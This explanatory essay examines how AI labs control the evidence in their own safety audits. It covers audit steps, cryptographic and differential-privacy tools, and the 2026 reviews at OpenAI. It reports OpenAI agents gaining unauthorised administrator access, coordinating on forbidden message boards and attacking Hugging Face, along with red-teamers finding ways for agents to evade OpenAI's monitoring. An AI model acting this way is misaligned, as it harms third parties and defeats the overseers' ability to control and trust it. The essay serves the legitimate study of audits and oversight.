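# Where trust sits when AI labs run the machinery of their own safety audits

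## The steps of an audit and what it means to trust each one

In an AI safety audit, an auditor examines the safety claims of an AI developer, or lab. The auditor is a person or organisation that the lab's management does not control. The lab might claim that its chatbot almost never explains how to build a weapon, or that the lab tests every model before release. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the claim and reports the result to a regulator, customers or the public. Financial auditors check company accounts in much the same way every year.

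Almost all the evidence for an AI audit comes from the lab's own machines. The lab records the conversations, stores the records, supplies the samples and runs the model that the auditor tests. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation after AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could redact their report. When a lab runs the equipment for its own audit, a pass shows at least that the lab could produce records consistent with passing. Whether it shows more depends on which equipment the lab controls and whether anyone else would notice if the lab misused it.

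A hypothetical lab's chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations in one month and breaks a safety rule in 1,000 of them, or 0.1 percent. The auditor wants to know that number, but the lab would prefer to report a lower one. The reported count could be too low without any malice, for example because a manager has a target to meet or an engineer never fixed a faulty logger.

### From scope to publication

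Eight steps lie between the million conversations and a published figure.

1. Lab and auditor fix the scope: which products, which dates, which rules. The lab could steer the audit away from the product with the most violations. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large labs, describes developers as the ones who decide when and how deeply to engage outside assessors.
2. The lab's systems record events. For AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning. A lab could switch logging off for some traffic, or keep the agent's final message and lose the tool call that did the damage.
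3. The lab stores the records. Somebody with database access could delete 600 of the violating conversations. A clean-up routine that erases everything after two weeks could do it with nobody intending anything.
4. Someone draws a sample. A random 10,000 of the million conversations would contain about ten violations. A lab that does the drawing could pick quieter ones, or run a query that happens to skip a language.
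5. The auditor runs tests on a model. The lab could connect the auditor to a more cautious model than the one its customers use, or pass off the model's answer to a different question as the real one, a trick that Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to spot.
6. A person or another AI system grades the answers. A lenient grader that misses three violations in ten turns 1,000 into 700.
7. The lab adds up the results. It could set aside "disputed" cases, or pad the total with automated test traffic so that the rate falls.
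8. The lab or the auditor publishes. The lab could delay a bad month, or redact the sentence that explains it.

Careless mistakes can also make the lab look worse. At step 6, a grader that raises one false alarm per thousand harmless conversations adds 999 false violations and nearly doubles the count. But the lab will look for a bug if it sees 1,999 violations where it expected 1,000, and it may not if it sees 400.

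### Confidentiality, correctness and completeness

An audit can protect three separate properties. Confidentiality means users' conversations, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the auditor's test questions are kept from people who should not see them. Correctness means the published figure is the result of applying the agreed calculation to the records. Completeness means the records contain everything that happened within the audit's scope.

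Suppose the example lab deletes 600 of its 1,000 violations, keeps the rest of the log in a vault that no outsider can open, and publishes the figure 250. Confidentiality holds, because no conversation has leaked. Correctness fails because the log in the vault holds 400 violations, and completeness fails because it should hold 1,000. If a cryptographic check then forces the lab to publish the actual count from the log in the vault, the lab publishes 400. An outsider can confirm that count without reading any conversations, but it is still 600 too low. Giving the auditor the full, unaltered log would produce the true figure of 1,000, but it would also expose a million private conversations to an outsider.

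Financial auditors have long worked with the last two of these properties. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies in the United States. Its standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, requires an auditor who relies on information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over them. The standard also ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company. Accountants can often find such a source, because a supplier keeps its copy of an invoice and a bank keeps a record of the payment. A chatbot conversation usually has only two parties, the user and the lab, and few users keep records. Completeness is therefore harder to check in an AI audit than in a financial one, and none of the cryptographic tools can establish it alone.

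Even an honest record can be incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) makes this point with the phrase "integrity is not coverage" and gives an example from a firm that provides verification services. The firm examined its own register of 3,413 public addresses and had to exclude 82 because its reading of them might have been incomplete. For 74 of those, the reading had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the firm's instrument. A digital fingerprint of such a reading is accurate, and a signature on it would be valid, but the reading covers only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to declare whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what the record-keeper left out and why. A lab could lie in that declaration too, but the lie would have to be specific, so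 a later discovery could contradict it.

### Three strengths of guarantee

Some protections hold whatever the lab does, some make cheating likely to be detected, and some depend on the lab's word. Cryptographers draw nearly the same distinctions among the parties to a joint computation. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell contrast "malicious" parties, who may do anything, with "semi-honest" ones, who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should. They add a category between these two, "covert" parties, who will cheat if they expect to get away with it. They had companies, politicians and diplomats in mind, and the description fits a lab with a reputation to protect well.

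Much audit evidence is weak, such as interviews, policy documents and logs that the lab could have edited. Under the PCAOB standard, asking company staff is not enough on its own to show that a control works. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors take the company's statements "largely at face value". Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at this level costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. At the highest, auditors could rule out material deception. Brundage and colleagues judged that level infeasible in January 2026 and possible by late 2027 only with heavy investment. They guess that either of the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year.

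Guarantees of the middle kind, which give cheating a known chance of being caught, take less computation than absolute ones. In Aumann and Lindell's basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation. The other party picks one at random to inspect and uses the other, which stays closed. A party that rigs a copy has at least a one-in-two chance of being caught, and using ten copies raises that to nine in ten. The simplest version takes only about twice the work of a protocol that trusts everyone to follow the rules. But the risk of being caught deters a lab only if it would lose enough by it. Suppose the lab gains G from a lie that survives and loses L from one that is exposed, and let p be the chance of exposure. The lab gains on average by lying whenever (1 − p)G is greater than pL. For honesty to be the better choice, L must exceed G when p is one half but only a ninth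 of G when p is nine tenths, though a mild embarrassment may be too small a loss even then.

Spot checks work on the same principle. Suppose the example lab keeps its full log but labels 600 of the 1,000 violations harmless. An auditor who re-grades 5,000 conversations, drawn at random from the million, has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false label (1 − 0.9994^5,000). The draw has to be random because, under the PCAOB standard, auditors may not project results from hand-picked items onto the whole. If the lab deletes the 600 conversations instead, the auditor will find nothing wrong even after re-grading every remaining record.

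*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) treats the model's owner as a powerful but untrusted helper and proves how much of the grading an auditor can leave to it. To catch a misstatement of size g, the owner grades on the order of 1/g² cases and the auditor only on the order of 1/g. For a misstatement of one percentage point, that means about 10,000 cases against 100, ignoring constant factors. The method is harder to apply to rare violations, because owner and auditor will sometimes grade the same answer differently, and the protocol works only while g is more than twice their average disagreement. To tell 1,000 violations in a million conversations from 400, a difference of 0.06 percentage points, the two would have to disagree on fewer than 300 of the million. Human graders are unlikely to agree that closely about safety.

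Even the strongest kind of guarantee doesn't ensure that the inputs to a computation are true. Cryptographers define perfect security by imagining an incorruptible third party that collects everyone's inputs and computes the answer. In Aumann and Lindell's version of that ideal, a dishonest party can still submit a false input. If a lab submits a log of 400 violations, a tamper-proof count will be 400 whether or not the log is accurate.

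One audit can therefore combine a sound calculation with a log that anybody could have edited, and the published figure deserves no more trust than the log. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria, which are who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor and lab share, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade becomes the audit's score, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs to defeat only one of the safeguards. An audit scores zero if the auditor runs the lab's own model over self-reported logs, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

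### The tools in plain words

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. If anyone changes a letter in one of the million conversations, the fingerprint of the log changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. An auditor who received the fingerprint in March can therefore tell whether the log the lab hands over in June is the same file. This strictness can be inconvenient. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a system that uses a hash to tie each proof about a model to one exact bundle of files, so any recalibration or update of the model voids all the earlier proofs.

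A commitment is a short published value that binds the lab to data it has not yet revealed. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires it to be hiding, so that nobody can work out the data from the published value, and binding, so that the lab cannot later open it to different data. A bare hash is not hiding when the secret is a small number. If the lab published the hash of its violation count, anyone could hash every number from 0 to 1,000,000 and find the match. The lab therefore mixes a long random string into the data before hashing, and reveals the string only when it opens the commitment. Binding holds as long as the underlying mathematics stands, but it starts only at publication, so a lab could delete 600 conversations on Monday and still make a valid commitment to the rest on Tuesday.

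With a zero-knowledge proof, the lab can convince an auditor that a statement about hidden data is true and reveal nothing else about the data. For example, it could prove that the log behind a commitment contains exactly 400 conversations that the agreed grading program flags. The lab can always prove a true statement and has only a negligible chance of getting a false one accepted. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system in which the lab first commits to its training data and model weights, and auditors later ask questions that it answers with proofs. The lab must commit before it sees the questions. Luck and colleagues showed that a lab that sees them first can build a model that scores over 99 percent on them and under 30 percent on fresh questions of the same kind, without breaking the cryptography.

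A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program running inside. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), an outsider can then check that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the approved model, prompt and grading rules were in place, that the file under evaluation is the one the applicant submitted, and that nobody changed the output afterwards. This means a lab can't swap the program unnoticed even if it owns the machine, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer and trust that the enclave stays sealed.

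Differential privacy deals with a leak that encryption cannot stop, because it comes from the published result. If the lab reports exactly 1,000 violations, and then 1,001 after one known user's conversation enters the log, every reader learns that this user's conversation broke the rule. Adding a little random noise to each figure blurs the difference. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, describe the parameter ε (epsilon) as a knob that sets how much blurring takes place. Take two sets of records, D and D′, that differ in one person's record, and a randomised procedure M that produces the published figure. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

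Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

One person's record can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is 1.11 when ε is 0.1 and 2.72 when ε is 1. When ε is 10, it is about 22,000, which is too large to guarantee much privacy. When ε is 0, privacy is perfect, but the figure is useless because the records have no influence on it.

Differential privacy limits what readers can learn about any one person from a published figure, but it does not guarantee that the figure is right. Somebody also has to check the lab's claimed value of ε. NIST, the US standards agency, has issued guidelines to help organisations assess such claims from software vendors. If a lab counts 1,000 violations and publishes 985 at ε = 0.1, it may have drawn the noise of −15 at random or chosen it to get a lower figure, and readers cannot tell which from the published number.

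## What labs control in the outside reviews of 2026

Two sets of outside reviews at OpenAI show in unusual detail how a lab and its auditors divide the steps of an audit, because many of the terms are public. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, non-profit groups that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. In November, OpenAI began a programme of longer "embedded" assessments, in which staff from four outside groups work inside the company.

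### The August investigation

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store on 26 June and that the last serious attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The evidence the investigators saw supported the end date, but they had no mandate to check the start date. Agents had been using forbidden message boards in training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI had described both at a security conference, but the investigation did not cover them.

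Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones that METR had already proposed for incidents of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate, so the investigators could say a lot about what the agents did but very little about how well OpenAI had supervised them.

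OpenAI also recorded, stored and supplied the evidence. The investigators couldn't search its systems themselves, but they could request more data and received it several times. For their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. On the second visit, OpenAI told them it had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators then noted in a draft report that their evidence was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back for a third visit. For that visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board.

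The larger set changed the investigators' account of events. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, wrote that their understanding of what happened and of what the agents wanted "shifted greatly" on the last visit (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). If OpenAI had held to the original plan of two days on site, the investigators would have had only the smaller set to work from.

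METR describes OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, and nothing in its report suggests that they chose the first set to mislead. Searching for signs of intrusion is a natural way to start, but it mostly finds what the searcher already knows to look for. If the example lab gave its auditor 285 conversations that its own filter had flagged, the auditor could learn what a violation looks like but not how many the filter had missed.

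The investigators tested whether the larger set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Partly on this basis, METR concluded that it had the vast majority of the relevant activity, although it couldn't rule out that agents had altered the board before OpenAI copied it. The test provides some evidence because the message board and transcripts were separate records, so comparing them could reveal a gap in either. But OpenAI supplied both, so the test is better at catching accidental omissions than deliberate deception.

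About 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased model, according to Jackson and Ford, and the investigators had no access to it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model and closed it to its own researchers too. The investigators relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. Some of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave the investigators computing credits, and they used about $400,000 worth. It also limited how fast they could work, and raised that limit tenfold between their first visit and their last.

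An auditor who runs the lab's own model over the lab's own logs scores zero on the scale of Ghanem and Al-Bander, described earlier. That seems too harsh here. The investigators reported that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had no reason to invent these findings, so its control of the evidence barely weakens them. Reassuring findings deserve more doubt. For example, OpenAI estimated that the main message board held at least 95 percent of the forbidden communication that passed through its software store. METR thought the estimate was consistent with what it had seen but did not investigate it carefully, so readers largely have to trust OpenAI for the figure.

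OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut a few numbers as trade secrets. The investigators state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers can't check this, but the investigators would damage their own reputation by getting it wrong.

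METR took no fee, but it said in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it was aware a report could discourage labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected judgement calls in the drafting and editing, although METR stands by its substantive conclusions. The admission is to its credit, and it shows that refusing payment does not remove the pressure to stay on good terms with labs. Listed companies pay their financial auditors, which creates a conflict of interest, but the law requires them to have an auditor, whereas a lab that dislikes a safety report can choose not to invite anyone next time.

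OpenAI also wrote its own account of the incident, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which names METR, Redwood and the security company CrowdStrike as outside parties it worked with. Being named there does not mean that they endorsed the report. METR had not seen it before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the agreed scope.

Jackson and Ford accept that there could be legitimate reasons for limiting the investigation, given the scale of the task and the short time. They object that OpenAI, which built the model and had every incentive to protect itself, decided who investigated and what they saw. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, likewise said that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer their data.

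### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside testers used to work mostly on models that were nearly ready for release. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but usually for specific capabilities. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier. Some dangers appear while a lab uses a model internally, and many depend as much on the lab's procedures as on the model. Apollo, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers, therefore asked for the same access employees have.

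Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised something close to that in September. Later that month, OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to work under, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Assessors would have enough access to challenge the company's assumptions. OpenAI would have time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

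OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Their assignments are quite different. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. The team will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice.

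METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI selected the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it and may sample from saved versions of the model, transcripts and OpenAI's monitoring records. This is a clear improvement on August, when OpenAI did the selecting. The arrangement doesn't cover events that OpenAI never recorded, or any other training run.

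Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but the public gets less from it than from an audit.

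Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the most complete terms. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. The team will work on OpenAI's premises, using its devices. They will see selected tests, many transcripts and a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and they can run some of their own tests. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and a place to work.

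Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to remove trade secrets and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The publication ban is the more serious restriction because an internal-only model drove the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in another such model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

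In return, Transluce may say publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. The right to report refusals is valuable because it shows readers where evidence is missing and makes refusing more embarrassing. But assessors can only report a refusal if they knew what to ask for. In August the investigators didn't learn how OpenAI had assembled the transcripts until their second visit.

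Apollo's redaction terms are similar, with a useful limit. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge for themselves. If a conclusion is published without its evidence, readers have to trust Apollo on a point they could otherwise have checked. That is still better than having to trust OpenAI, provided Apollo is independent and saw enough evidence.

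By early December, there was already a dispute over whether Apollo would see enough. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had limited the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. It is too early to tell who is right, but two of Apollo's four questions concern tests and internal use, and nobody could answer those from one part of one model's training.

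### What employee-level access would change

Critics compared the programme with Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, who said that the scopes were very narrow, only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and nobody could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because credible groups will be doing valuable work, but thinks OpenAI has so far fallen short of what Altman pledged.

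OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside experts, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

A lab's cooperation with outside evaluators can still lead to an alarming report. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was the first to promise embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman's pledge was a response. Anthropic announced access for METR in October. NPR notes that a November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models alarmed people in the field and led to calls for regulation.

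An outsider with an employee's access could browse records without asking for each one, follow up a remark in a chat channel and notice that a dataset was missing. This would help most with scope and sampling, the steps that delayed the August investigation. The lab would still run the loggers and databases, and could close the outsider's account. In the example lab, an engineer with full access to the database would find only 400 of the 1,000 violations if a clean-up routine had erased the other 600 the week before. But she might find an old message that mentioned the routine, which is a good argument for letting assessors read Slack.

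METR had already shown at OpenAI what deeper access can reveal. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how one researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and learned that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. A review of existing monitoring records would probably not have revealed this gap in coverage, because the unmonitored runs would have left no records.

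### Secrecy, security and privacy

Labs have real reasons for restrictions. The reasoning of an unreleased model could help a competitor copy it, and OpenAI cited intellectual property for most of the cuts that METR marks. Security is the best argument for screening staff and keeping the work on company devices, since a stolen model could do great harm. It is also a fair reason to quarantine a model that has just attacked another company, even if investigators would have liked to question it. Privacy is a reason to limit access to chat records, because users who tell a chatbot about an illness or a divorce have not agreed to let an auditor read those conversations.

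Each reason supports some restrictions better than others. Secrecy can justify cutting a passage from a report, but not limiting the assessor to transcripts the lab picked. A vetted assessor at a company desk could draw transcripts at random and leak no more than if the lab had chosen them. Neither secrecy nor security is much of a reason to set a date range that excludes the first signs of trouble. Privacy is a weak reason to restrict access when the transcripts come from a lab's own tests, as they did in August, because they include no customer conversations. It is a much stronger reason for the example lab, where a random sample of 10,000 conversations would show an outsider the private affairs of thousands of people.

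### AEF-1 and the assurance levels

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of groups that test AI models, publishes a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it worked under. On independence, Transluce will be able to report that it took no fee and kept editorial control, but also that OpenAI approved its staff. On access, it can list what it requested and what it got. Transparency is harder because of the ban on reporting results about internal-only models.

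A shared list of conditions lets readers compare reviews without searching footnotes to learn which groups chose their own samples. It also gives small evaluators something to cite when a lab offers worse terms. But a lab can still refuse a request and let the assessor document the refusal, which helps readers judge the review but doesn't give them any more information about the model.

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 covers short audits that rely heavily on what the company provides, and AAL-4 covers continuous verification. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of these developers.

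By this measure, the August investigation is near AAL-1. It lasted six days and used evidence that OpenAI supplied. It did better in one respect, because the investigators tested how complete that evidence was. The embedded assessments last longer, and METR's freedom to sample within a training run should support more confidence about that run. But time alone does not raise the level, because four months spent on one part of one model's training could yield a very reliable answer about that part and almost no information about the company.

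### Interviews, attestations and whistleblowers

When auditors can't inspect a system themselves, they can ask the people who run it. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had put its datasets together. Such conversations take little effort and can reveal gaps that the files don't show. Von Arx says in the NPR report that employees tell assessors what they are missing. Interviews can show auditors where to look, but they can't establish a number. An honest employee of the example lab, for example, might say that there were about 400 violations because that is the number in the database.

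Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. A signed attestation turns an informal remark into a statement the company stands behind. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to its announcement as Mowshowitz quotes it. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over the most awkward evidence, because Apollo could not independently establish an employee's account of something that left no record.

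An attestation's value depends on what happens if it is false. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. By the calculation in the previous section, that penalty deters only lies that would gain the lab less than $1 million if the chance of exposure is one half, or less than $9 million if it is nine in ten. Delaying a major model could easily cost a large lab more than that, so most of the deterrence has to come from lost customers and reputation. Many false statements would also fall outside the law. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50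 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so it would probably not cover a false count of ordinary rule violations.

Whistleblowers can supply information that is lost when a lab deletes its logs. If a manager at the example lab ordered the deletion of 600 conversations, at least one engineer probably knows about it. SB 53 forbids labs from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents for reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the law. But it protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not reports to outside assessors. An employee who told Apollo about a missing dataset would have to rely on other laws or the company's goodwill for protection.

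That goodwill came into question in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the August investigation. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts in ways that used to be normal. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. An outsider can't settle who is right, but employees will decide for themselves how freely to talk to an assessor, and the assessor won't know what they held back.

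Whistleblowing also fails when nobody knows that anything is wrong. For example, an automatic clean-up routine could erase records of violations without any engineer noticing. Interviews, attestations and whistleblowers are therefore more useful against deliberate deception, which somebody has to carry out, than against an unnoticed fault in the records.

### What European and Californian law require

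SB 53 does not require labs to undergo outside audits. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but a lab that used none could comply by saying so. Labs may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Keeping the full text could help an audit, since investigators could later compare it with the published version.

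The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires more of the companies that sign it. Its safety and security chapter commits them to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, which EU law classes as posing "systemic risk", in addition to running their own tests. A lab can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the lab searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the underlying law, the EU AI Act, by other means.

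Signatories to the code also commit to giving some independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including versions with fewer safeguards, and to not taking legal action against them for research in good faith. A signatory may delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days, unless publishing sooner would materially increase the risk. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI sets no such time limit on its ban, but that ban concerns internal-only models, which this part of the code doesn't cover.

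The European Commission's powers back up the code. Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information. For a lab with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, so a one-in-ten chance of paying it would outweigh any gain below €30 million. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code, so these experts don't need an invitation from the lab. But these powers concern models on the EU market, and they may not reach a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

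## Central, local and shuffled collection of safety data

Privacy is the best reason to keep an auditor out of the example lab's chat records, but the auditor only wants a count of the conversations that broke the rule. Differential privacy offers three ways to produce that count without giving the auditor the conversations. In the central model, a curator holds the raw records, computes the total and adds noise to it once. In the local model, each person adds noise to their own report before anyone else sees it. In the shuffle model, each person adds much less noise than in the local model, and a separate party mixes the reports so that nobody can trace one to its sender.

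Suppose for simplicity that each of the lab's 1,000,000 conversations belongs to a different user. If one user had twenty of them, an ε of 1 per conversation would give that user a weaker guarantee, an ε of 20. Fioretto and colleagues call this controlled weakening "group privacy."

### The lab counts and adds noise

In the central model, the lab is the curator. It grades every conversation, finds 1,000 violations and adds a random number to the total. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2011) gives the standard method, which is to draw that number from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero) of scale 1/ε. One person's record can change the count by at most 1, so this noise makes the count ε-differentially private.

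The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε. When ε is 1, that is about 1.4, and the published figure is within 3 of the lab's count 95 percent of the time. The noise does not grow with the number of conversations, so a large lab loses almost no accuracy.

The lab still records, stores, grades and adds up the data, and the auditor still gets the lab's count. If the lab has deleted 600 of 1,000 violations, the figure it publishes will protect privacy well but will be close to 400.

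### Users report to the auditor

In local collection, users or businesses that build products on the lab's model report directly to the auditor, so the lab can't lower the count by deleting its own log. This gives the auditor evidence from outside the company, which chatbot audits usually lack.

Steinke (2020) reports in *Multi-Central Differential Privacy* that Google, Apple and Microsoft have all used the local model to collect statistics from their own users. They did this to avoid holding the raw data. An AI lab already has the conversations, because its servers generate the model's half of each one. In an audit, the noise added under the local model would therefore protect users from the auditor rather than from the lab.

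The simplest local method is randomised response, which the statistician Warner proposed in the 1960s to encourage people to answer sensitive survey questions truthfully. Each user's device works out whether the conversation broke the rule. It sends the true answer with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and the opposite answer otherwise. When ε is 1, p is about 0.73. A "yes" is then 2.72 times as likely to come from a violating conversation as from a harmless one, which is exactly the ratio e^ε that differential privacy allows. Violations are so rare that a "yes" reveals little about its sender. It raises the chance that the conversation broke the rule from 0.1 percent to 0.27 percent.

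The auditor can still estimate the total. If n users report and k of them had a violating conversation, the expected number of "yes" reports is

E[Y] = n(1 − p) + k(2p − 1).

The auditor therefore subtracts the false "yes" reports that would arrive if nobody had a violation, and scales up the remainder:

estimate of k = (Y − n(1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

With no violations at all, the million users would send about 268,900 "yes" reports. The 1,000 violations add only 462 to that, while the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of 443. Dividing by 2p − 1, which is 0.46, gives an estimate that is right on average but has a standard deviation of about 960. The general formula is

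standard deviation = √(n·p(1 − p)) / (2p − 1) = √n · e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1).

An error of 960 on a true count of 1,000 makes the estimate nearly useless. The estimate would be negative in about one month in seven, and the auditor could not tell 1,000 violations from 400. Reading 1,100 conversations picked at random would be about as accurate. It would expose those 1,100 people completely, whereas randomised response reveals very little about each of a million people.

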